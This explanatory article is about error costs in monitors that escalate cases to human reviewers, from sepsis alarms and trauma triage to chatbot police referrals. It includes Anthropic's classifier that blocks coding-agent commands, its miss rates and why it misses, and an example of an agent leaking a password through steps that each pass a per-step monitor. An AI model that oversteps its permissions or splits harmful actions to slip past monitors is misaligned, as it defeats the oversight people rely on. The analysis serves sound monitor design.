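# Missed escalations and false alarms: unequal error costs in AI systems that alert human reviewers

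## Escalation errors and how they are counted

Many automated systems monitor more events than people can read and pick out the few that a person should review. Hospitals use them on patient records, AI companies on conversations with chatbots, and software teams on the commands that coding agents (AI programs that write and execute code) propose. Passing a case to a person is called escalation. A monitor can fail to escalate a dangerous case (under-escalation, or a miss), or it can escalate a harmless one and waste a person's time (over-escalation, or a false alarm). Doctors call these errors under-triage and over-triage. The two rarely do equal harm, and anyone who wants to trade one against the other needs a count of each.

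A hospital sepsis alarm is one example of a system that alerts human reviewers. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's own organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a medical records software company, supplies a model that scores each patient's risk from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. When the score crosses a threshold, which each health system sets, a clinician receives an alert. The clinician is the reviewer, who looks at the patient and decides whether to order tests, start antibiotics or do nothing. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 731 hospitals were using the current version by August 2025. An approval gate for a coding agent works the same way. The agent proposes a command, the monitor scores its risk, and a command that scores above the threshold waits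 until a person approves or rejects it.

### Four outcomes and four rates

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluates Epic's model on 31,951 stays at three hospitals around Boston. The model ran silently during the period studied, so nobody saw its scores and they could not affect care. The table groups the stays by the outcome an alert threshold of 25 would have produced, alongside a hypothetical stream of 100,000 events.

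| Outcome | Did the case need a person? | Did the monitor escalate? | Boston hospitals | Invented stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct escalation | Yes | Yes | 650 | 90 |
| Miss | Yes | No | 399 | 10 |
| False alarm | No | Yes | about 3,830 | 4,995 |
| Correct non-escalation | No | No | about 27,070 | 94,905 |

Such a table gives four rates. The miss rate is the share of dangerous cases that the monitor does not escalate, here 399 of 1,049, or 38%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it escalates, about 12%. The base rate is the share of all cases that are dangerous, 3.3%. Precision, which medical papers call positive predictive value, is the share of escalated cases that are dangerous, 14.5%.

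People often confuse these rates because their denominators differ. In Boston, a false-alarm rate of 12% would have meant that more than 85% of alerts were false, not 12%. A count of escalations alone gives none of the four rates, so it can't show whether a monitor is careful or careless. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, pointed out that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had published its referral count with no baseline.

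### Rare dangers make most alerts false

In the invented stream, 100 of the 100,000 events are dangerous. The monitor has a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, so it catches 90 of the 100 and also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless events. That makes 5,085 alerts, of which 90 are real: 1.8%. With base rate *b*, miss rate *m* and false-alarm rate *f*, the general formula is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{b(1-m)}{b(1-m) + (1-b)f}$$

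Better detection barely improves precision. A monitor that missed nothing, with the same false-alarm rate, would reach a precision of just under 2%. If one event in ten were dangerous, the original monitor would raise 9,000 true alerts and 4,500 false ones, so two alerts in three would be real, even though only the rarity of danger had changed. To make half the alerts real at the original base rate, the designers would have to reduce the false-alarm rate to about 0.09%, some 55 times lower.

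Design, and luck with the population, can still affect the false-alarm rate. Wong and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model in four US health systems, using the threshold at which it caught 60% of septic patients in each. At the University of Michigan, 4.1% of the stays they analysed involved sepsis, and 13% of alerts were real. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, sepsis was less than half as common, yet 20% of alerts were real, because the false-alarm rate was 4%, compared with 17% at Michigan. Both sites ran the same model, tuned to local records. Wong and colleagues suspect that it works better for infections patients already have when they arrive than for those that develop in hospital.

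All of these figures are per patient, but clinicians receive alerts one at a time. When Wong and colleagues checked whether sepsis followed within four hours of each score above the threshold, precision fell to between 2% and 4%. Tuttle and colleagues found a similar drop, from 14.5% per patient to about 4% per prediction, or 24 false alerts for each true one. Counting per patient suits decisions such as whom to put on a watch list, but counting per alert is a better guide to workload and to the risk of alert fatigue, in which people respond less after many alerts that required no action.

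A miss rate also depends on which cases it includes. Epic's model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, and Wong and colleagues excluded patients who became septic before a reliable score was available. These patients made up 30% of all septic patients at Michigan. Counting them as misses raises Michigan's miss rate from 40% to about 58%.

### Wrong predictions and reviewers' errors

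An escalation is a judgement that a person should look at a case. It usually rests on a prediction about what is wrong, but the judgement can be right even when the prediction is wrong. *Sepsis Prediction for the General Ward Setting* tested a sepsis monitor on stored hospital records, and the monitor alerted on 3,532 stays. Only 11% of those met the definition of sepsis, but 29% had some sepsis-related treatment or outcome within 48 hours of the first alert, including 167 transfers to intensive care and 21 deaths. A doctor would probably have wanted to see some of the patients whose alerts were counted as false. The 29% is a generous measure, though, because its largest component is laboratory cultures, and an order for a culture shows only that a doctor suspected an infection.

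Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, replaced most approval prompts in its coding agent with an automated classifier that blocks risky commands and prompts the user only after repeated blocks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped and raised false alarms on 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that the company examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger, such as a command that overwrites shared code history, but had treated an earlier remark by the user as consent. Teaching the classifier more about dangerous commands would therefore do little to prevent those misses.

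Reviewers also make mistakes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session where one approval prompt showed a plainly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 143 times, or 13.6%. Approving the command counts as the reviewer's error, since the approval gate correctly raised the prompt. Safety depends on the system miss rate, the share of dangerous cases that neither monitor nor reviewer stops. If those testers reviewed alerts from the invented monitor above, they would stop about 12 of the 90 dangerous events that reach them. The system miss rate would then be 88%, even though the monitor's own miss rate is 10%. Real users may well do better, since the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, but the two rates can clearly differ widely.

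When a system has more than one threshold, identifying where a miss occurred takes care. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT user for violent content and sent the account to human reviewers, and the company banned it. In a letter to a Canadian minister, OpenAI wrote that it had seen no "credible and imminent planning" that would justify a referral to the police. In February 2026, according to AP's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago* (2026), the 18-year-old user killed eight people in British Columbia. If this was an under-escalation, the error was made by the people who decided not to refer the account to the police, since the automated system had already escalated it to them.

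### Late, misdirected and cumulative cases

The table of four outcomes does not show when an alert came. In the Boston data, the scores of the 399 missed patients passed 25 at the time sepsis set in, too late to count as a warning. Tuttle and colleagues classed these patients as misses, but they would be successes under a looser definition. Even among the 650 successes, the median warning was only two hours.

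Researchers who run prediction contests have had to write the clock into the score. One contest, eRisk 2026, asks systems to detect depression from a person's online discussions, released one round at a time. As *Snugi-AI-v2 @ eRisk 2026 Task 2* (2026) sets out the rule, a miss costs 1, and a correct alert at round *k* costs

$$1-\frac{1}{1+e^{k-50}}$$

The penalty for an alert is therefore less than 0.01 at round 45, 0.5 at round 50, and 0.99 at round 55, which is nearly the penalty for a miss. *Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data* (Reyna, Josef and colleagues, 2020) used a gentler slope to score a sepsis contest. It gave the most credit to an alert six hours before onset, less to earlier or later ones, and a small penalty to those more than 12 hours ahead, because such early warnings may not be useful.

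Both schemes assume that danger begins at a definite point. *Tackling a Challenging Corpus for Early Detection of Gambling Disorder* (2025) describes a contest where that assumption failed because every user was already at some risk. The task became detecting when a user's risk went from worrying to urgent, and a miss rate means little there until someone defines that threshold.

Alerts can also be late because of how people handle them. Many hospitals mute a patient's alarm for some hours after it sounds. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the model was barely better than chance at ranking patients who were about to become septic above the others. They think this is probably because an early false alarm silences the later, correct alert.

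An alert that reaches someone who cannot act on it should be counted as a miss. A literal count would record an escalation because a person received the case, but a reviewer is someone who decides what to do, and if the recipient has no power to decide, the danger continues as it would have without the alert. Anthropic explains that when Claude Code runs without a user interface, there is nobody to ask, so the software ends the process after repeated blocks. In organisations, people who know about a case may also lack the power to act on it themselves. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, about a dozen OpenAI employees discussed warning the police about the Canadian user, but management decided against it.

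Harm that accumulates is harder still, because no single event deserves an alert. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that reads a password, writes it to a public file and uploads the file. Each step can pass as routine, but together they leak the password. A monitor that scores steps one by one can score every step correctly and still miss every leak.

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, examines this problem in the rules for reporting AI incidents to authorities. It develops eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response and applies them to ten incidents. In one, users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. A single image might rate 2 or 3 on a five-level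 severity scale, and escalation on severity starts at 4, so a rule that rates images one at a time never triggers. The paper proposes grouping incidents that share a root cause and occur within a set period, then rating the group. EU rules for financial firms already require this for computer failures, while California's law on advanced AI models refers to "a single incident".

The same paper describes rules whose wording makes reports late. Under the Californian law, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) becomes reportable only after it has led to death, injury or property damage.

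Even when assessed as a group, the Grok images reached only level 3 in each category of harm under the scale's written descriptions. The assessors chose to escalate because they judged the whole to be worse than its parts. The exercise covered only ten incidents, and the framework's designers were the assessors, so it identifies a gap in the rules but does not measure how many incidents the rules would miss.

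Some harms don't even form a distinct group of incidents that can be collected. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A rule that triggers on the presence of harm would fire every week or never. Gomez and colleagues propose treating such harms as banks treat fraud losses, by setting a baseline and escalating when the rate, severity or spread of the harm changes abnormally. The unit of counting is then a period of time, and a miss is a week in which the rate exceeded its limit and no one was alerted. Someone still has to choose the baseline, and developers currently hold most of the data.

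### Disagreement about the right label

Every rate so far depends on knowing which cases needed a person. Turan had three simulated reviewers, language models given different temperaments, label 125 coding-agent actions. Their agreement was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of the actions safe, while the cautious one called 45 safe. Simulated reviewers are weak evidence about people, but doctors disagree too. In *Diagnosing sepsis is subjective and highly variable*, Rhee, Kadri and colleagues (2016) sent the same five case descriptions to intensive-care specialists, whose diagnoses varied widely.

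*Discordant identification of pediatric severe sepsis by research and clinical definitions* shows how much an error count can depend on the standard used for scoring. Physicians and a set of formal criteria agreed on 94% of 6,925 children in intensive care, but that figure includes thousands who were obviously not septic. Of the 706 children whom either method labelled as having severe sepsis, both methods identified only 301; physicians alone identified 137, and the criteria alone identified 268. A monitor that reproduced the formal criteria exactly would make no errors when scored against those criteria, but when scored against the physicians' judgments, it would miss 31% of the cases and nearly half its alerts would be false.

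Labels can also depend on what people did at the time. The usual research definition of sepsis requires that a doctor ordered cultures and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody noticed or treated is not counted as a case. If a monitor also overlooked that patient, its error is not counted as a miss. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and also that an alert may prompt the orders that later mark it as correct.

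The last difficulty in counting errors is hindsight. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that British Columbia is suing OpenAI over its decision not to warn the police. A court has yet to test the allegations. Judged by the outcome, the June 2025 decision was a miss. Judging it by what the reviewers could see that month requires knowing how many accounts looked equally alarming but were not followed by violence, and a count of referrals does not include those accounts.

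## Why a missed escalation usually costs more, and when it does not

Designers of monitors commonly accept many false alarms in order to avoid a few misses. *Misaligned by Design* (2025), an economics working paper on how engineers train such systems, illustrates the reason with pneumonia: diagnosing it in someone who doesn't have it is an inconvenience, but failing to detect it in someone who does can be fatal. Spelled out, the case for treating a miss as the costlier error has four premises:

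- The harm from a missed danger is larger than the cost of a review.
- That harm is often irreversible.
- A reviewer checks a false alarm before anything happens, but nobody checks a case that the monitor does not escalate.
- People notice false alarms and correct them, while misses stay hidden until someone comes to harm.

All four hold in many systems, but each of them fails somewhere.

### A large harm against a small cost

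The cost of a miss is the harm that an escalation would have prevented, which can be much less than the harm that occurred. If reviewers stop half of the dangerous cases that reach them, an escalation prevents half the harm on average. Reviewers like the paid testers who stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands would prevent less than a seventh of it.

Even after that discount, a missed escalation can be much worse than a false alarm. *Association of Sociodemographic Factors With Overtriage, Undertriage, and Value of Care* measured both errors among patients recovering from major surgery. Patients who received more intensive care than they seemed to need (over-triage) had median costs of $16,200, against $14,100 for matched patients. Of those who received less than they seemed to need (under-triage), 1.5% died in hospital, against 0.7% of their matches. Taken at face value, these figures mean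 that 125 cases of over-triage would add roughly $260,000 in spending, while 125 cases of under-triage would add one death. Most health systems would pay more than that to prevent a death. But the over-triaged patients also died slightly more often than their matches (0.3% against none), so either unneeded intensive care does some harm or the matching left out something that had worried the doctors.

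Many false alarms can together cost more than a few misses. The invented monitor described earlier raised 4,995 false alarms and missed 10 dangerous events. At five minutes per review, the false alarms would take 416 hours, about ten weeks of one person's work. They cost more in total than the misses unless one miss costs about 500 times as much as one false alarm. A death easily costs that much, but a badly handled customer complaint probably does not. Frequent false alarms can also make reviewers less attentive to real ones.

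A false alarm takes up reviewer time, which the monitor's owner pays for, but it may do more harm to other people. A false sepsis alert can lead to a patient being given unnecessary antibiotics, and patients with minor injuries can crowd an emergency room that others need urgently. These harms are easy to overlook because they do not fall on the owner, and a comparison that omits them will favour escalation too strongly.

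### Harm that cannot be undone

Early escalation has a value beyond the harm it prevents on average, because it leaves room to change the decision later. A trauma centre can discharge a patient who did not need its care, whereas a patient taken elsewhere by mistake may die before anyone can correct the error.

Many misses are recoverable, though. Epic's sepsis model scores each patient every 15 minutes, so one score that is too low may delay an alert only briefly. Some false alarms cause permanent harm. A surgeon cannot undo an unnecessary operation, and a company cannot restore the privacy of a conversation that the police have read.

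How much a reviewer can still repair depends partly on when the case arrives. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment that the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba ran in August 2024 with 647 customer-service workers on its Taobao marketplace, covering 680,676 chats. The company randomly assigned 302 workers to supervise an AI agent that answered routine enquiries while they handled the other chats themselves. The other 345 handled all their chats without the agent. An algorithm monitored the agent's chats and called in the worker when a request exceeded the agent's abilities or the customer showed frustration. Workers could also take over on their own judgement.

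The table sets the 11,069 chats that the agent began against similar chats that control workers handled alone. A repeat contact means the customer came back about the same issue within seven days. Customers rated chats out of five.

| How the chat reached a worker | Chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm detected a technical problem | 4,879 | +19.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
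| Algorithm detected frustration | 954 | +40.8% | +6 percentage points | −0.93 |
| Worker stepped in first | 1,362 | +9.5% | −3.2 percentage points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| It never did | 3,874 | −64.6% | No clear change | −0.86 |

Workers could repair technical failures, though doing so made the chat longer. They did much worse when the algorithm alerted them to a frustrated customer, which tended to happen late in the conversation. They also seemed to try less hard in these chats, replying more slowly, sending fewer messages and offering fewer solutions. Wang and colleagues suggest that the workers thought these chats were beyond saving. When workers decided for themselves to take over, they usually did so earlier, and ratings fell by a little over half as much.

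Alibaba randomised who worked with the agent, but not when workers stepped in. Customers who became frustrated may have been harder to please from the start, and the matching could not identify the control customers who would have become frustrated with an AI agent. Workers presumably stepped in where they saw a chance to help, so an algorithm that alerted them earlier might not do as well, and it would raise more false alarms.

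In the experiment, workers who had the agent also saw ratings rise by 0.09 points on the chats it never touched, apparently because they had more attention to spare. The gain was small, but those chats made up 94% of the total. Each needless escalation would use up some of that attention.

### Whether anyone checks

At an approval gate for a coding agent, the user can resolve a false alarm with little effort by reading the command and approving it. If the monitor fails to escalate a dangerous command, the command runs. This difference between the two errors comes from the system's design, and a different design can remove it.

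When a monitor suspends an account or freezes a bank card based on its score alone, a harmless customer loses access immediately, and any review comes afterwards, as an appeal. Human review also offers little protection in practice when reviewers confirm nearly every alert. Anyone who assumes a false alarm does little harm because a person will check it therefore needs to know how often reviewers reject alerts.

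Cases that the monitor does not escalate may also get a second check. Alibaba's workers started 1,362 of the 7,195 takeovers, almost a fifth, before the algorithm alerted them. Nurses still visit patients whose sepsis scores are low. If a hospital cut those visits because it had a monitor, misses would become more dangerous even though the monitor's miss rate had not changed.

### Errors that nobody sees

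Reviewers complain about false alarms but not about missed escalations, because they don't see them. Designers who respond to complaints will therefore tend to raise the alert threshold, and the resulting misses may go unnoticed for years.

In 2015, ambulance services in Ontario adopted new rules for deciding which injured patients to take to a trauma centre, a hospital equipped and staffed for severe injuries. Tillmann, Nathens and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Accuracy and the 2015 Field Trauma Triage Criteria Update*, found that under-triage, the failure to take severely injured patients to a trauma centre, fell by 15% when the rules took effect and then rose by 2.4% a year. They suspect that crews returned to old habits as time passed after the training. They needed 11 years of records from across the province to detect the rise. A trauma centre could not have detected it alone because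 the missed patients had gone elsewhere.

False alarms can be just as hard to detect once someone has acted on them. A patient who takes unnecessary antibiotics usually recovers, so the treatment looks like a success. If the police visit someone and no attack follows, the visit may have prevented one or been unnecessary. A miss that ends in a public disaster gets far more attention than thousands of false alarms, and designers then face pressure to make their systems escalate more.

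When misses go unnoticed, there are probably more of them than the monitor's owner believes, though being hidden does not make each miss worse. This is a reason to have people examine a random sample of the cases the monitor did not escalate. It is a reason to escalate more only if the sample turns up misses.

### Trauma triage puts numbers on the asymmetry

Like a monitor, an ambulance crew at the scene of an accident has to decide which cases to escalate. The crew has a few minutes to decide who is seriously injured and should go to a trauma centre, and who can go to an ordinary hospital. Chatbots that give medical advice now have to make a similar choice.

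American trauma systems aim to miss at most 5% of seriously injured patients and accept over-triage of up to 35%. Newgard, Fischer and colleagues explain in *National guideline for the field triage of injured patients* (2022) that the systems accept more over-triage, which wastes limited resources, to avoid deaths. They cite research in which seriously injured adults treated at the highest-grade trauma centres were 20% less likely to die in hospital, and 25% less likely to die within a year, than those treated at ordinary hospitals.

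The figures are usually credited to the American College of Surgeons, which verifies trauma centres in the United States, but they appear to be goals rather than conditions of verification. The College's current manual, *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient* (2022, revised July 2025), lists both error rates among the things that centres should review. When asked in its *2022 Standards Q&A* whether older requirements, such as the one on under-triage, still apply, the College replies that the 2022 standards stand on their own and that centres should flag both errors for review. A checklist from Iowa's Department of Health and Human Services still gives "the optimal goal of less than 5 percent undertriage".

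Performance falls far short of the goal. In Ontario, 23,597 of 37,174 severely injured patients (63.5%) went first to a hospital that was not a trauma centre. Some of them had made their own way there, and about a tenth of the population lives too far from a trauma centre for a crew's decision to matter. *Injury Severity Score Precision for Determining Undertriage in Trauma Consultation Patients* reports under-triage between 15% and 85% in seven studies of a later decision, whether the hospital calls its full trauma team. According to *Efficacy of the Protocol for Trauma Team Activation in Taipei*, no trauma system that serves all patients in its region meets the limits on under-triage while keeping over-triage acceptable.

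Ontario meets the 35% limit on over-triage if the rate is calculated over all patients with minor injuries, 12.3% of whom went to a trauma centre. But 52.9% of the patients who arrived at trauma centres had minor injuries, so Ontario exceeds the limit if the rate is calculated over arrivals. The first figure is a false-alarm rate, and the second describes the trauma centres' workload.

The targets allow far more false alarms than misses. If Ontario's system had operated at their limits, missing 5% of badly hurt patients and over-triaging 35% of those with minor injuries, it would have made about 1,860 misses and 81,300 false alarms, or 44 false alarms for each miss. Its trauma centres would have received more than twice as many patients as they did. The system actually made 28,494 false alarms, not many more than its misses. Ontario's crews probably could not tell at the roadside who was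 badly hurt, though they may instead have valued the two errors very differently from the expert panels.

The number of false alarms needed to catch each additional patient can rise steeply. *Efficacy of a two-tiered trauma team activation protocol* describes a Norwegian hospital that changed its rules for calling the trauma team. Under-triage fell from 28.4% to 19.1%, while the share of team calls for patients without major injuries rose from 61.5% to 71.6%. For every 100 patients with major injuries, the hospital caught about nine more and made about 90 more false calls. That is roughly ten false calls for each additional patient caught, compared with an average of 1.6 per patient caught under the old rules. The patients in the two periods may have differed, so these figures are approximate. Some false calls also took fewer staff under the new rules, because the hospital sent a reduced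 team to less worrying cases.

Skill can reduce both errors. Before the change, ambulance crews with an anaesthetist under-triaged 9% of major injuries, compared with 62% for crews without one, and also made proportionally fewer false alarms. The two groups may have attended different kinds of accident, however. In South Korea, *Right patient to the right place* found that under-triage fell significantly between 2016 and 2021 as doctors gave crews more guidance.

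The evidence that under-triage kills is less consistent than the targets suggest. The Korean study linked it to higher mortality. *Trauma team activation following motor vehicle accidents*, a German study, cites earlier work in which mortality was 30% among patients who met the criteria for a full team but did not get one, and 21% among those correctly triaged. The German study had few under-triaged patients of its own, and none of them died. *Evaluation of Prehospital Undertriage in Relation to Trauma Team Activation* followed a small group at 12 trauma centres and found no clear harm.

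Comparisons like these are hard to interpret because crews tend to overlook patients who look less ill, who are more likely to survive anyway. *Is level 1 trauma care necessary for all severely injured older patients?* studied 10,899 Dutch patients aged 70 and over. Mortality was lower outside the major trauma centres, but the patients there had less severe injuries. Newgard and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit of trauma centres is less clear for older adults, who are also the group that crews under-triage most. A single 5% target counts all these misses equally, though the harm from each probably varies a great deal.

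The guideline does not apply to mass-casualty events, where the usual asymmetry can weaken or reverse. After a bombing, a lightly injured patient labelled critical may occupy a surgeon whom a dying patient needs. In a series of past bombings, deaths among critical patients rose with over-triage. In later simulations, over-triage could raise or lower deaths, and the number of critical patients relative to treatment capacity mattered more. When reviewers have no spare capacity, a false alarm for one patient can have the same effect as a missed escalation for another.

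### Referring chatbot users to the police

The police receive far less information about a chatbot user than a trauma centre receives about a patient, and they can do more harm by acting on it. The dispute over OpenAI's handling of the Tumbler Ridge account is about how to weigh that harm against the risk of a killing.

OpenAI had banned that account without telling the police. The attack came about eight months later, on February 10, 2026, killing eight people and injuring about 25 others, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). The ban had not kept the attacker off ChatGPT. After the police named her, OpenAI discovered that she had a second account, the Canadian Press (2026) reported.

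In its February 26 letter to the Canadian government, OpenAI said it had loosened its criteria for referring accounts to police some months earlier. Reviewers no longer expect a user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and specialists in mental health and behaviour help with difficult cases. The company wrote that it would refer the June 2025 account to police under the new criteria. It also promised direct contact with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of its automated systems' thresholds.

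*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports allegations that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police. OpenAI denies the allegations. If they are true, a looser threshold would not have been enough to prevent the missed escalation, because people had already recommended a referral.

The case for more referrals is that the harm can be large and permanent, and that the police act as a further check. They may know about earlier incidents or weapons in the home, which a company reading chats cannot see. Officers can also look at the evidence and decide to do nothing. A company that bans an account without referring it can no longer monitor the user, and it hasn't alerted anyone else who could.

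The civil-liberties case begins with how rare attackers are. Suppose that 100 of a chatbot's 500 million users are planning an attack, and that the company refers 80 of them to the police but also wrongly refers only one in 100,000 harmless users. The police would receive 5,080 referrals, 5,000 of them about harmless users. Some of those users would be writing fiction, and others would be in a mental-health crisis, where a visit from armed officers can end in detention or injury. In some countries, police attention is dangerous whatever the user intended. People who expect a chatbot to report them may also stop disclosing violent thoughts, which would remove both the warning and the chance to steer them towards help.

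Those numbers are invented, and OpenAI's actual total of just over 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026 is far smaller. Even if every referral had been a false alarm, fewer than one user in a million would have been affected. With so few referrals, the harm to wrongly referred users could be smaller than the harm from a single missed attack, so the company's decision to loosen its criteria is defensible. The objection gets stronger as the criteria loosen further, because finding each additional attacker is likely to require referring more harmless users than the last. The referral count alone does not show how quickly the number of harmless users referred per attacker rises.

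The balance between the two errors also depends on the response. OpenAI has promised to direct distressed users to local helplines and other support, which would do very little harm to a user who poses no threat. Like the reduced trauma team in Norway, a milder response makes a false alarm less harmful, so a company can use it on weaker evidence. But it would probably do less to stop someone who had already decided to attack.

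## Turning a cost ratio into a threshold

OpenAI lowered a threshold when it loosened its criteria for referring accounts to the police. A company can calculate where such a threshold should lie if it can say how bad a missed escalation is relative to a false alarm. The calculation takes a few lines, but finding reliable numbers for it is much harder.

### From two costs to one probability

Suppose a monitor estimates that a case has probability *p* of being dangerous. If the monitor lets the case pass, the expected cost is *p* times the cost of a miss. If it escalates, the expected cost is 1 − *p* times the cost of a false alarm. Assume for now that correct decisions cost nothing. Escalating is then cheaper when

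$$p \times C_{\text{miss}} > (1-p) \times C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

Dividing both sides by the cost of a false alarm leaves only the cost ratio *R*, and the condition becomes *pR* > 1 − *p*. Solving for *p* gives the threshold:

$$p > \frac{1}{1+R}$$

With equal costs, the threshold is 50%. A ratio of 9 gives 10%, and a ratio of 99 gives 1%. A monitor with a 1% threshold will escalate many cases that are almost certainly harmless, which is correct behavior if the ratio is right. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though the payment is probably legitimate.

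Elkan's version of the rule lets all four outcomes have a cost:

$$p^* = \frac{C_{\text{false alarm}} - C_{\text{correct pass}}}{(C_{\text{false alarm}} - C_{\text{correct pass}}) + (C_{\text{miss}} - C_{\text{correct escalation}})}$$

However detailed the cost accounting, the threshold depends only on the ratio of two extra costs. One is how much more a missed escalation costs than a correct alert, and the other is how much more a false alarm costs than correctly not alerting.

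That ratio can differ from case to case. In Elkan's card example, the bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment, loses $20 by annoying the customer when it refuses a legitimate one, earns 2% of the amount by approving a legitimate one, and loses the whole amount by approving a fraudulent one. It should therefore refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud exceeds 15%, but a $1,000 payment if the probability exceeds 4%. The potential harm from a coding agent's commands varies at least as much, from overwriting a scratch file to deleting rows from a production database, so a single threshold will be too strict for some commands and too lax for others.

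### When every escalation takes a reviewer's time

Reviewers spend time on real dangers as well as false alarms. If the cost of every escalation is one review, Elkan's formula reduces to the cost of a review divided by the cost of a miss, or 1/*R* instead of 1/(1 + *R*). This raises the threshold only from 1% to 1.01% at a ratio of 99, but from 33% to 50% at a ratio of 2.

This variant is older than Elkan's paper and comes from machines that read printed characters. Such a machine could either name a character or reject it for a person to inspect. Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, states the best rule, which he had derived in 1957: reject when the most probable reading has a probability below 1 − *t*, where

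$$t = \frac{C_{\text{reject}} - C_{\text{correct}}}{C_{\text{error}} - C_{\text{correct}}}$$

If a correct reading costs nothing, *t* is 1/*R*. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) applies the same rule to AI agents that can act on their own prediction or hand the decision to a person. If a wrong action costs four times as much as an escalation, the agent should escalate whenever its chance of being right is below 75%.

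Some monitors can also block cases without human review, so they need two thresholds. Suppose a miss costs 100 times as much as a review, and blocking a harmless case costs 10 times as much as a review. The monitor should then allow cases with less than a 1% probability of being harmful, block those above 90%, and send the rest to a reviewer.

These thresholds assume that reviewers stop every danger escalated to them. If they stop only a share *s*, the threshold becomes 1/(*sR*). The testers in Anthropic's study stopped 13.6%, which gives a threshold of about 7% at a cost ratio of 100. Poor review justifies fewer escalations because a review that rarely changes the outcome is worth less of a reviewer's time, but improving the review would usually be the better response.

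### When the probabilities are wrong

The rule also assumes the monitor is calibrated, meaning that one in 100 of the cases it rates at 1% is dangerous. If two in 100 are, a monitor set to alert at 1% is in effect alerting at 2%, as though the cost ratio were 49 instead of 99.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in an agent's confidence shifts its effective threshold by the size of the bias, and that the expected cost rises as the bias grows in either direction. For example, an agent that should escalate when its chance of being right is below 75%, but overestimates that chance by ten percentage points, will escalate only when the true chance is below 65%.

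Bias in the monitor's probability estimates matters more when the threshold is low. A bias of one percentage point hardly matters at a threshold of 50%. At a threshold of 1%, a monitor that understates danger by one point does not escalate until the true probability reaches 2%, and one that overstates it by one point escalates practically everything. The higher the cost ratio, the more precisely the monitor has to estimate very small probabilities, and there are few real cases to check those estimates against.

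A common cause of miscalibration is a change in the base rate. Developers often train monitors on data in which dangerous cases are far more common than in real use. Elkan shows how to correct the estimates if the base rate is the only thing that has changed. In terms of odds, with *b* the old base rate and *b*′ the new one, the correction is

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{b'/(1-b')}{b/(1-b)}$$

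If a monitor is trained on data in which half the cases are dangerous but used where one in 1,000 is, a score of 90% corresponds to a true probability of about 0.9%, which is below a 1% threshold. Applying the 1% threshold to the uncorrected scores would mean escalating as if a miss cost almost 99,000 times as much as a false alarm.

Some monitors rank cases well even though their probabilities are wrong. Elkan's example is naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier whose estimates tend to be too close to 0 or 1. He recommends testing cut-offs on labelled cases to find the best one instead of trusting the formula. A single cut-off may not be enough if the errors in the probabilities vary between classes. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

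Miscalibration also undermines audits that estimate a monitor's misses without labeled cases. If the probabilities are right, their sum over all the cases the monitor let pass is the expected number of misses. Chow proved a similar result for character readers. Fukunaga and Kessell (1972) simulated the method with estimated probabilities in *Application of Optimum Error-Reject Functions*, and the calculated error rate was far below the real one. An overconfident monitor underestimates the probability that some cases need escalation, which causes many misses and also makes the estimated number of misses too low.

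### Anthropic's two-stage classifier

Many monitors give only a yes or no, with no probability to compare against a threshold. Their designers have to compare the total cost of each option instead. Anthropic has published error rates for Claude Code's command classifier that make this comparison possible.

The classifier has two stages. The first gives a one-word answer and is instructed to err towards blocking. Commands that it flags go to a second stage, which reasons through the same information before deciding. The second stage can clear false alarms but cannot catch dangerous commands that the first stage let through. Compared with the first stage alone, the full pipeline lowers the false-alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4% but raises the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%.

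Suppose each flag led to one human review. The table shows what each option would produce per 100,000 commands at two invented base rates.

| | 1 in 100 dangerous | 1 in 1,000 dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone: false alarms | 8,415 | 8,492 |
| First stage alone: misses | 66 | 7 |
| Full pipeline: false alarms | 396 | 400 |
| Full pipeline: misses | 170 | 17 |
| Extra false alarms per miss avoided by using the first stage alone | 77 | 778 |

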